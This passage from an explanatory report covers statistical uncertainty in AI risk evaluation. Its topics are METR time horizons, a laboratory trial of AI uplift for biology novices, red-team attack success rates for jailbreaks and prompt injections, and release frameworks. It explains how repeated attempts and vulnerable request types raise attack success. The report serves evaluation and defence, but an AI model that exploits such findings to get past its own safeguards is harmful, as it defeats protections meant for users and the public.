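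METR's tasks differ from ordinary work, and no prior on the time horizon would solve that problem. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, extrapolated METR's results to September 2026 and obtained an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real research work inside the company. Horizons are also 40 to 100 times shorter, according to Kwa's note, when AI models have to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Even the interval for Opus 4.6 is narrow compared with these gaps.

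METR publishes its beliefs, mostly in words. In its November summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called it "unlikely" that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Readers can attach very different probabilities to such a word, as the EPA's advisers did to "likely". In the same month, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. That range expresses a belief, but METR did not say how probable it was. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) quoted the range and brought forward their forecasts for automated AI research, mainly because of the central figure.

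Outsiders have little chance of checking how METR arrived at that range. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. A prior for the time horizon would be easier to challenge, because critics could reanalyze METR's public data with their own prior.

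## A laboratory trial of AI help for novices in biology

METR's time horizons describe what an AI model can do by itself. For some dangers, a release committee also needs to know the model's uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than without it. Tests of an AI model's own knowledge are a poor guide to uplift. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks in biology benchmarks are no longer informative, and even a perfect score would not show that a beginner could use the answers in a laboratory.

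In the summer of 2025, the research non-profit Active Site tested biology novices with and without help from a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) analysed the results in two ways in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. People with AI did slightly worse than people without it in the planned analysis, but somewhat better in a multilevel Bayesian model added later. Both analyses gave wide intervals, and readers have taken the trial as evidence of no uplift, a modest benefit, and a limit on the danger.

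### Design and results

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus any AI model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Participants worked alone in a laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with a goal for each task but no instructions. The tasks were harmless versions of steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

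The main outcome was whether someone completed all three core tasks.

| Task | With AI | Internet alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (preparation) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 |
| RNA quantification (follow-up) | 10% | 7% | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 |

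None of these differences was statistically significant, although the difference in cell culture was close (p = 0.059). Participants with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average.

### The planned test

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with AI and five without. The risk ratio, which is the AI group's completion rate divided by the internet group's, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by about three quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times the internet group's rate.

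The p-value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well in about 76% of such trials. A reader could easily mistake this for a 76% probability that AI doesn't help, which the planned test can't provide.

Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. Two more completions in the AI group would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They would have needed nearly 2,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of about a third, which is what the later model estimated. A non-significant result was therefore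 likely whether AI gave no help or a moderate amount.

### How pooling moved the estimate

Hong and colleagues then turned to results that the main test had left out. Five tasks and 153 people gave 765 results, of which 279 were successes. Their multilevel model can be written as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = difficulty of the task + skill of the participant + effect of AI on that task

Here p is the chance that a given person succeeds at a given task. The model partially pools the effects of AI on the five tasks. Hong and colleagues used the fitted model to simulate each participant's results and calculated risk ratios from the simulations.

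| | Planned test | Multilevel model, core tasks | Multilevel model, new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it estimates | Completion of all three core tasks | Completion of all three core tasks | Success at a "typical" task that nobody attempted |
| Successes used | 9 | 279 | 279 |
| Risk ratio | 0.79 | 1.32 | 1.42 |
| 95% interval | 0.24 to 2.62 (confidence) | 0.69 to 2.35 (credible) | 0.74 to 2.62 (credible) |
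| Probability that AI helps | Not available | 78% | 85.5% |
| Chosen in advance | Yes | No | No |

The raw numbers show why the estimate rose from 0.79 to 1.32. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production, so anyone who succeeded at both virus production and cloning had completed the whole sequence. In the AI group, 14 people produced the virus and 4 of them also succeeded at cloning, compared with 9 and 5 in the internet group. The planned ratio of 0.79 is below 1 because fewer of the AI group's virus producers also succeeded at cloning, a difference that involves only a few people.

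The multilevel model attributes most of that difference to chance. It assumes that skilled people tend to succeed at several tasks, and that this tendency is equally strong in both groups. The estimate then depends mainly on how the groups did on each task. Multiplying the ratios for virus production and cloning gives 1.54 × 0.85 ≈ 1.3, close to the model's 1.32.

The model's estimate also appears much more precise. On a logarithmic scale, its credible interval for the core tasks is about half as wide as the confidence interval, as if the trial had been nearly four times as large. The extra precision comes partly from additional data and partly from the assumption that AI has similar effects on different tasks.

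That assumption is questionable here. Hong and colleagues found from the chat records that AI gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often gave wrong answers about cloning. If cloning was an exception, pooling made AI look more helpful with cloning than it was.

Another problem is that more people in the AI group reached virus production because more of them had succeeded at cell culture, the earlier task. Among those who had, 26% of the AI group and 21% of the internet group went on to produce the virus, a ratio of 1.23 instead of 1.54. A model that treats the two tasks as separate evidence about AI counts part of the AI group's advantage twice. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate the effect of AI on a single task from the effects of prerequisites and of participants' choices about what to attempt.

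### The cost of choosing a model afterwards

Hong and colleagues registered the planned analysis before they learned which participants had used AI. They added the multilevel model because completion rates were too low for the planned test to be informative. That is a good reason, but analysts who choose a method after seeing data can end up favouring one that gives an interesting answer. The credible interval doesn't include the uncertainty from this choice, because it is calculated assuming the chosen model.

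They reduced the risk by fitting four models and choosing one by cross-validation, which measures how well each model predicts results left out of the fit. The choice did not depend on the size of the uplift, and all four models gave similar pooled estimates. The two models that allowed for differences in skill scored much better (−309 and −311, where higher is better) than the two that did not (−363 and −365). But partial pooling across tasks scored almost the same as estimating each task's effect separately, so the data give little support for the pooling itself.

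Hong and colleagues could also have pooled only the three core tasks, or chosen other priors. Five tasks provide little information about how much the effect of AI varies between tasks, so the interval for a new task must depend heavily on the prior for that variation. The Bardi Jawi fish surveys, with only five years of data, had the same weakness. Researchers repeating the trial could avoid the problem of hindsight by registering the multilevel model as the main analysis.

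### Two limits of 2.62

The confidence interval from the planned test and the credible interval for a new task both end at 2.62 by coincidence. The first interval is about completing three particular tasks and rests on nine successes, while the second is about a single hypothetical task. The match therefore does not mean that two independent methods found the same ceiling on uplift. The multilevel figure that corresponds to the planned test is 2.35.

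Hong and colleagues say that their "95% credible upper bound" of 2.62 excludes larger effects, but their statistical model still gives those effects a probability of 2.5%. The bound also applies to average novices using the AI models of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn elsewhere in the paper that their results may not be suitable for estimating worst-case risk, and a committee that saw only the phrase "upper bound" would miss this warning.

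### How people read the result

The multilevel model gives a 78% probability that AI helped, and even the planned test could not rule out a doubling. The trial therefore does not establish that AI gave no uplift, though that is the simplest reading of it. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) describe a dispute between people who thought the trial confirmed the importance of hands-on skill and people who thought the AI models were not good enough yet. Both explanations, like the article's title, assume there was no uplift. Treating a result as zero because its interval includes "no effect" is the same shortcut that Vivalt and colleagues suspected development officials of taking.

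In its summary, Active Site, which ran the trial, reports a "positive trend" and says that the AI group did better on 16 of 17 steps. Its best estimate of the uplift for an average novice is between 0.69 and 2.4 times. This range is the Bayesian credible interval for the core tasks, although Active Site introduces it by saying that the "confidence intervals are wide". Few readers would be misled, since most people already interpret confidence intervals as if they were credible intervals. It matters more that the summary doesn't mention that the researchers chose this analysis afterwards.

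The paper's abstract goes further than the interval and associates AI with "a modest performance benefit". Part of the support comes from another Bayesian model, which estimated how far participants got through each task and gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress. This is useful evidence about partial progress, but a committee worried about finished viruses would still have to judge how often partial progress leads to success.

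Some details changed when others reported the result. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, reports a "roughly 1.4-fold improvement in step-by-step advancement", but 1.42 is the ratio for succeeding at a whole new task. The post describes the uncertainty in words, calling the improvement "statistically uncertain but directionally consistent". It contrasts the result with a computer-based study in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate, and concludes that AI is lowering the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. The trial's interval supports the contrast between the two studies, because its upper end of 2.62 is well below four.

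In an essay on METR's website, a member of the trial team discusses what policymakers can do with such evidence. The writer says the many caveats in scientific results "sit uneasily" with policymakers' demands for clean yes-or-no answers. The writer also reports that the trial led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat, but doesn't name any release decision that changed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial, so AI companies had at least some interest in the answer.

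### Forecasts made before the trial ended

A survey gives better evidence of how the result changed beliefs. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the completion rates before the results were known.

| | Internet alone | With AI |
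|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| 95% confidence interval for the result | 3% to 14% | 2% to 13% |

Parry and colleagues conclude that most respondents overestimated both rates. The intervals in the last row of the table, calculated from the number of completions, support this more strongly for the AI group. The overall forecast of 12% for people without AI is inside that group's interval, so the underlying rate could have been 12%. The forecast of 27% for people with AI is far above the interval for the AI group. Although the trial found no significant difference between the groups, it gave strong evidence against the large uplift that many experts had expected.

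Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the respondents answered again after learning the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The change was small given that the result surprised most respondents, but it may have been reasonable, because the risk of an outbreak depends on much more than whether students can complete three tasks in eight weeks. Respondents had also seen each other's forecasts by then, so the results may not account for the whole change. Nobody compared people who saw only the completion rates with people who also saw an interval.

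### What different thresholds would imply

A committee could avoid the argument over whether the trial found uplift by deciding in advance how much uplift would be dangerous. The table gives the probability that the true risk ratio exceeds each of several possible thresholds. Hong and colleagues report two probabilities in the first row. The rest are approximations, calculated by treating each result as normally distributed on a logarithmic scale and, for the planned test, using a nearly flat prior.

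| Risk ratio above | Planned test | Multilevel model, core tasks | Multilevel model, new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (any uplift) | 35% | 78% | 86% |
| 1.5 | 15% | 30% | 41% |
| 2 | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.1% | less than 0.1% | less than 0.1% |

The committee that regards a missed danger as nine times as bad as a needless restriction restricts a model when the probability of danger is above 10%. For completing the core tasks, both analyses lead it to the same decision at every threshold in the table, which is to restrict the model at 1.5 or lower and release it at 2 or higher. The shift from 0.79 to 1.32 doesn't change its decisions because the planned estimate is lower but also much less certain.

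If the committee considered the two errors equally bad, its cut-off would be 50%. The analyses would then disagree only in the first row, about whether AI helps at all. Most of the public argument was about this question, but few committees would restrict a model for any uplift, however small.

If the committee used the figure for a new task, with the 10% cut-off and a threshold of 2, it would restrict the model. It should have a reason for using that figure, because success at a single step is less worrying than completing a whole sequence, and the new-task figure depends more on the pooling assumptions.

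Committees might prefer a threshold in percentage points. The METR essay gives 15 points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find. The median forecasts of all 77 respondents for the two groups (12% and 27%) also differed by 15 points. The planned test estimated the difference at −1.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −9.9 to 6.9. A policymaker who asked whether AI had added 15 points could therefore have had a clear "no", but not a clear answer about whether AI had doubled the internet group's rate, because a doubling would add only 6.6 points, which is just inside the interval.

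The trial can't show which threshold is right, because that depends on how uplift in a laboratory affects the risk outside it. Parry and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a repeat in which 25% of people with AI succeeded and 5% of people without it. With this five-fold uplift, the median estimate of the outbreak risk roughly doubled, from 0.3% at baseline to 0.7%. These are guesses about a very rare event, and the middle half of forecasts made before the results ran from 0.005% to 1%. But a committee needs estimates like these to turn a risk ratio into a loss.

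### What uplift researchers worry about

In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. (An RCT, or randomised controlled trial, assigns people to groups by chance.) The interviews took place in July and August 2025, during the Active Site trial, and two of the paper's authors also worked on that trial. The 16 studies discussed had a median of 110 participants, so the trial was fairly typical in size.

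The researchers described nine challenges. Paskov and colleagues left statistical precision out of their framework because the challenges were mostly about what a study measures, whether AI caused the difference, and whether the result applies elsewhere. A credible interval covers little of this. The researchers' concerns fit the Active Site trial closely:

- **Changing AI models.** Developers can update an AI model during a study. Participants in the Active Site trial gained access to GPT-5 in August and Claude Opus 4.1 a few days before the end, so the result is an average over a changing set of models.
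- **Skill with AI.** One researcher expected complete novices to show little uplift until they had learned to use the tools. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training, yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the AI to examine. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.
- **Choice of people.** Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals who have different motives. Someone with partial training might also benefit from AI well before a beginner does.
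- **Choice of tasks.** A study can cover only some of the ways to cause harm, and finding no uplift in one doesn't rule it out in others.

One interviewee said that studies often confuse how well people use AI today with how well they would use a released model after several years of practice. The trial's interval describes the first, while a release committee mostly cares about the second. The committee could widen the interval to allow for this, but it would be using judgement, not data from the trial.

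The interviewees considered analysis after the fact useful but no substitute for good study design. One recommended estimating the size of an effect as well as testing its direction, which supports reporting the multilevel result alongside the planned one. Paskov and colleagues sensibly advise policymakers to base decisions on several studies with different designs. However, three of the 16 studies were never expected to be published, so a regulator may see only part of the evidence.

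### Newer AI models

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, re-examined the trial's chat records and notebooks for cloning, the task where the AI group had done worse. They found that many people had requested several options for materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. Hands-on skill had looked like the main obstacle because Hong and colleagues had recorded that 56 of the 60 people who requested materials asked for the right ones.

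This raises the success rate at the practical stage from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29). The 41% is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 26% to 59%, and the people who got the planning right may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, the increase suggests that wrong advice from AI was a large part of the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues found that AI models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and give better answers to poorly written questions, so they expect future trials could show more uplift. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, likewise warn against relying on beginners' lack of laboratory experience for security.

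The upper limit of 2.62 therefore doesn't apply to current AI models. The multilevel model could generalise to new tasks because its data covered five different tasks. But the data didn't show how uplift changes from one generation of AI to the next, so the credible interval doesn't account for better AI models.

Tests of newer models have mostly been quicker and further from real laboratory work. In November, OpenAI reported one that measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out on its own (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). Testers can run a simulation before a release, but it doesn't measure what a beginner could do with the model's help. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, according to the METR essay, which proposes running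 such trials about twice a year to check the faster tests that companies run for each release.

Active Site intends to repeat the study. The forecasters' median prediction is that 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks in a 2026 version. A trial of the same size would detect an uplift of 15 percentage points about four times in five, but it would probably again miss a doubling of the completion rate. A committee that wants to act on smaller effects will have to use the posterior, and should agree on the threshold and the statistical model before anyone sees the results.

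## Intervals on red-team attack success rates

In the Active Site trial, participants used AI models with the safety filters switched off. A released model has its filters on, so a release committee also needs to know how often people can get past them. Testers find out by red-teaming, which means trying to make a model do what it should not. The attack success rate is the share of these attempts that succeed.

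An attack success rate depends heavily on what the testers chose to try. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the rate as an estimate of a probability. That probability has no meaning until testers specify which forbidden requests they draw from, what the attacker knows and may do, what counts as success, and how they combine repeated attempts. If two rates differ in any of these, putting intervals around them doesn't make them comparable.

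Red-team attempts fall into groups by forbidden request, type of attack and tester. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) shows how much the tester can matter. Eight AI models attacked two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 in a test of faithfulness. The published intervals imply about 1,500 attempts by each attacker on each version.

| Attack success rate (95% confidence interval) | Smaller Llama | Larger Llama |
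|---|---|---|
| Least successful attacker | 2.5% (1.8–3.4%) | 1.7% (1.1–2.5%) |
| Average of all eight | 5.5% | 5.4% |
| Most successful attacker | 10.3% (8.8–11.9%) | 13.0% (11.4–14.8%) |

If the attempts were independent, the margin of error for each average would be about 0.4 points. A committee that saw only the averages would think the two versions were equally safe, and would not learn that one attacker did about twice as well as the average.

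### No successes in 300 attempts

Suppose testers make 300 attempts and all of them fail. As with a perfect benchmark score, the textbook margin of error is zero, but a Bayesian analysis gives a more useful answer. The usual prior for a success rate is a beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. After k successes in n attempts, the posterior is another beta distribution:

Beta(a + k, b + n − k), with mean (a + k) / (a + b + n)

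A uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, has a = b = 1. The posterior mean is therefore 1/302, or 0.33%. The probability that the true rate exceeds some value x is (1 − x)³⁰¹. This falls to 5% when

x = 1 − 0.05^(1/301) ≈ 1.0%

The table compares that 95% upper bound with the bounds from two other priors. The Jeffreys prior, a common default, puts more probability near 0% and 100%. The other prior suits an analyst who expects a rate of about 2% because an earlier model had that rate.

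| Prior | Posterior mean | 95% upper bound | Successes in a million similar attempts, at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.33% | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.17% | 0.6% | 6,400 |
| Earlier model, Beta(2, 98) | 0.50% | 1.2% | 12,000 |

Under the uniform prior, another 300 attempts would have a 50% chance of producing at least one success. A committee that reads "0%" as "this doesn't happen" would expect none, even in a million attempts. The count in the last column may be more useful to a committee than the percentage, since the road-salting students treated even a 20% chance of ice as low.

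All three priors assume that the rate is not exactly zero. Someone who thought it 50% likely that the attacks could never work, and spread the other 50% evenly over all rates, would be 99.7% sure after 300 failures that they never work. That prior is hard to defend, because Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, sampled answers to the same requests repeatedly and found that many requests that seem to fail have a small chance of success.

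The bound also assumes 300 independent attempts. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, grouped attack prompts with similar meanings and found that counting every prompt as independent overstated the sample size by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. If the same range applied here, 300 attempts would be equivalent to between 54 and 231 independent ones, and the upper bound would be between 1.3% and 5.3%. Their multilevel model corrects for the grouping, but its intervals can be too narrow. In one test it estimated a success rate of 26%, with a credible interval from 24% to 28%, while a version that used people's groupings of the prompts estimated 20%.

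The judge that decides whether each attempt succeeded, usually an AI model, can also make mistakes. If it catches only 80% of real successes, the upper bound rises from 1.0% to 1.2%. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, testers will see about three successes in 300 attempts even when there were none. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two AI systems both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This is because the judge misses more real successes on the first system and wrongly flags more harmless answers on the second.

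People can also disagree about what counts as a success. SecurityWeek reported that when a researcher claimed to have bypassed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replied that the model had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general, public information.

### Why an average does not limit the worst attack

The strongest objection to these intervals is that attackers don't choose attacks at random. They look for one that works and repeat it. Suppose a model always refuses 99 of 100 forbidden requests and complies with the remaining one half the time. The average success rate is 0.5%, and enough testing can make its interval arbitrarily narrow. But an attacker who knows which request sometimes works has a 99.9% chance of success within ten tries.

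Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, found a similar pattern in OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. They sent the model each of 100 harmful requests many times and calculated a separate beta posterior for each one. The model seemed to refuse most of the requests more than 95% of the time. But there was a 90% probability that it refused at least one of them less than 2% of the time.

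How much this matters depends on the harm. If each success does a small amount of damage, as with abusive text, the expected damage is proportional to the average success rate multiplied by the number of attempts, so the committee needs the average and its interval. If one success could be disastrous, or attackers share what works, the average is the wrong measure of risk, even if its interval is narrow.

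### Reporting the worst group

Testers can report the most vulnerable group with its own interval, but this takes many more attempts. If the 300 failed attempts were 10 of each of 30 attack types, the upper bound for any one type is 24%, compared with 1% for the average. Bringing every type's bound down to 1% would take about 300 attempts of each type, or 9,000 in total.

Kher and colleagues estimated how many requests had a refusal rate above a given threshold. To reduce the number of attempts needed, they always chose the request whose next result they expected to be most informative. At a 95% threshold, this method saved few attempts on the harmful requests, because the model treated nearly all of them alike. At thresholds of 80% or lower, it saved 54% to 84% of the attempts.

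The estimate for the most vulnerable attack type is also the most sensitive to the prior. With a separate uniform prior for each of the 30 types, the posterior median success rate for the most vulnerable type is about 29%, even though no attack of any type succeeded. A multilevel model would give a much lower figure, but partial pooling could again hide a type that really is more vulnerable. Using the model's estimate to choose where to test next would be safer than treating it as an upper limit on the risk.

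*Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) uses a multilevel Bayesian model to estimate how attack success depends on the attack strategy, the category of harm, the language and the form of the prompt. It reports 95% credible intervals and counts an effect as credible if its interval excludes zero. That rule helps show whether a model is weaker in one language than another, but a committee also needs the attack success rate for the combination of these factors where the model is weakest.

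### Success as a function of the number of attempts

If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. When p is 1%, that chance is about 98% for 392 tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because of a published comparison in which a new attack method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new method got 392 responses to each request and the older one got only one, so the scores are weak evidence of which method is better. In their own test on an older Llama model, they sent each request 50 times with no attack method and the model's randomness set high. At least one of the 50 responses counted as harmful for 83% of the requests.

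Testers can rarely afford thousands of tries at every request. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict the result from a smaller number. They assume that success rates vary between requests according to a beta distribution and estimate its parameters from n tries at each request. The prediction for a larger number, N, is

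success within N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − success within n tries) × (n/N)^α

where α is the beta distribution's first parameter. For example, if 60% of requests succeed within 100 tries and α is 0.3, about 80% should succeed within 1,000.

They tested this on 159 harmful requests, with three attack methods, two target models and two judges. Predictions for 1,000 tries, based on 100 tries, were wrong by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method that used each request's observed success rate was wrong by 12.0 points. It treated requests with no successes in 100 tries as if they could never succeed, and its prediction was too low in 11 of the 12 tests.

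The number of tries can also change which attack looks most dangerous. One method was less successful than another on a single try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth, so a committee that compared them on single tries would have misjudged which was more dangerous.

Feng and colleagues also give a formula for confidence intervals, which allows for error in α but treats the observed success rate within n tries as exact. If the committee cares about similar requests that nobody tested, a rate of 60% on 159 requests has its own margin of error of about 8 points. Changing the judge also changed the success rate within 1,000 tries by up to 10 points.

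### Modelling the tail

A company that will receive millions of requests may want to know about requests far more likely to produce unwanted behaviour than any it tested. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, estimate the chance p that each test request produces the behaviour. They convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such requests are. Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger number of requests.

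Suppose the most effective request in 100 succeeds 0.01% of the time, and the most effective in 1,000 succeeds 0.1% of the time. On this line, the most effective in 100,000 would succeed about 2% of the time.

Forecasts based on 100 to 1,000 requests predicted the success rate of the most effective request among 10,000 to 90,000. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. For a forecast of 2%, a factor of ten either way is 0.2% to 20%. The forecasts are accurate enough to warn of a problem that testing has not yet revealed, but not to show that a model is safe.

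Jones and colleagues give no uncertainty estimates for their forecasts and leave them to future work. They also assume that requests after release resemble those in the tests, so their method covers attackers who keep trying the same kinds of request, but not those who adapt or invent a new kind of attack. The same limit applies to an interval for the worst group and to a curve of attack success against number of attempts.

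### What system cards and an independent report provide

AI companies publish red-team results in system cards, documents that describe a new model's safety tests. The table covers OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), VentureBeat's and The Decoder's reports of results from two 2026 Anthropic cards, and an independent June report by the Italian research institute AI4I (2026). A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals. A prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page.

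| Test | Figures given | Stated conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, fixed set of jailbreaks | Refusal rates with 95% confidence intervals | "Significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Astra, attackers who adapt over several turns | How often the model withstands every attempt, by number of attempts | OpenAI's most robust frontier model to date |
| Astra, prompt injections from the security firm Gray Swan | 8.5% success within 15 attempts (27.0% for Sol), from 1,810 attacks, with no interval | "Improved robustness" |
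| Claude Opus 4.6, prompt injections | Rates by setting, safeguards and number of attempts | VentureBeat: the risk depends on where a business uses the model |
| Claude Opus 5, prompt injections in a browser | No successes in 129 scenarios | The Decoder's headline: "may have solved" the problem |
| Two models tested by AI4I | Attacks based on a list of 7,826 harmful aims, with the limits described in words | Even the best models are "reliably breakable" |

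The intervals on Astra's jailbreak results cover only sampling error. OpenAI used AI models to write the prompts and told them to defeat its earlier models. The card acknowledges that the earlier models are therefore expected to have lower refusal rates. This biases the comparison in Astra's favour, however narrow the intervals are. In a separate account of its safety work, OpenAI reports, without intervals, that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests and Sol refused 59%.

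The card also uses statistics inconsistently in its conclusions. On tests with images, it reports that Astra generally improved and that a decline in one category, hate, "is not statistically significant", but it doesn't say there whether the improvements were significant.

The 8.5% for prompt injections is an average over scenarios, so it doesn't show how often a more persistent attacker would succeed. If all the scenarios were equally vulnerable, the rate would reach about 45% after 100 attempts. If 8.5% of them were easy to attack and the rest impossible, it would stay at 8.5%. OpenAI's jailbreak tests are more informative because they measured success at different numbers of attempts.

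OpenAI treats zero counts more carefully than most developers do. Astra never attacked a decoy that the testers had planted in a hacking exercise, and OpenAI warns in the system card that this doesn't show the model would respect every limit in real use. With an upper bound on the attack rate, readers would also know how often the model might attack the same kind of decoy.

In Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, attack success rates depended on the setting. In a restricted coding environment, VentureBeat reports, an attack failed in all 200 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate is about 1.5%. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the rate without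 safeguards would have passed 78.6% within ten attempts, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.

Those two percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, so they may come from only 14 scenarios. In that case, with a uniform prior, the 95% credible interval for the rate with safeguards would run from 32% to 79%. A committee could not then be confident about how much the safeguards helped, even if Anthropic had repeated each attack many times.

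The Decoder's headline about Opus 5 treats a zero success rate as close to proof. With 129 independent scenarios and a uniform prior, the upper bound is 2.3%, so about one similar scenario in 43 could still be vulnerable. The article also ranks Opus 5 first on Gray Swan's test, where 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, against 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5. Even with 1,810 independent attacks on each model, the margin of error for that difference would be about 1 percentage point, so their order is uncertain. Comparing Opus 5's 2.0% with Astra's 8.5% would be even less reliable, unless both companies used the same attacks and similar safeguards.

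Sampling error is less of a concern in AI4I because it tests thousands of harmful aims. A success rate of 1% on 7,826 independent attempts would have a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points. The limits AI4I describes are about coverage. For example, it ran only part of one series of attacks, so the result for Claude Fable 5 is a minimum. AI4I asks readers to treat the results as a description of the models' robustness, not as a single safety score.

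AI4I also points out that even a small success rate produces a steady stream of harmful outputs when a model handles millions of interactions a day. This is a good reason not to round 1% down to zero. But most users are not attacking the model, so a committee estimating harmful outputs should multiply the rate by the expected number of attacks, not by all interactions.

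## What companies' and regulators' release rules do with uncertainty

A credible interval can affect a release only if the company's rules call for it or the people applying them consider it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are voluntary rules for the most severe risks. Each describes dangerous levels of ability, called capability thresholds, and what the company should do when a model reaches one. Companies can follow the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to show that they comply with EU law. NIST's draft AI 800-2 (2026) is voluntary guidance on running automated benchmarks.

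| Rule | Who decides | Main evidence | Statistical uncertainty | Margin of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Risk reports every three to six months | No rule on intervals | No figure |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Company leaders, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | Automated tests with preset "indicative thresholds", plus expert studies | No rule on intervals | No figure, but test results count as a lower bound on ability |
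| Google, version 3.1 | An internal governance body | A documented argument that the model is safe enough | Left to internal judgement | No figure |
| EU code | The company, which reports to the EU's AI Office | Model tests and estimates of risk | The company must allow for it | Required, but the company chooses the size |
| NIST draft AI 800-2 | Nobody, since it doesn't cover releases | Benchmark results | Testers should quantify it | None |

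The EU code goes furthest, requiring companies that sign it to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability, improvements after testing, and doubts about the safeguards. Sampling error is only one part of the uncertainty it has to cover. Two companies could follow the code, choose very different margins and reach opposite decisions about the same result.

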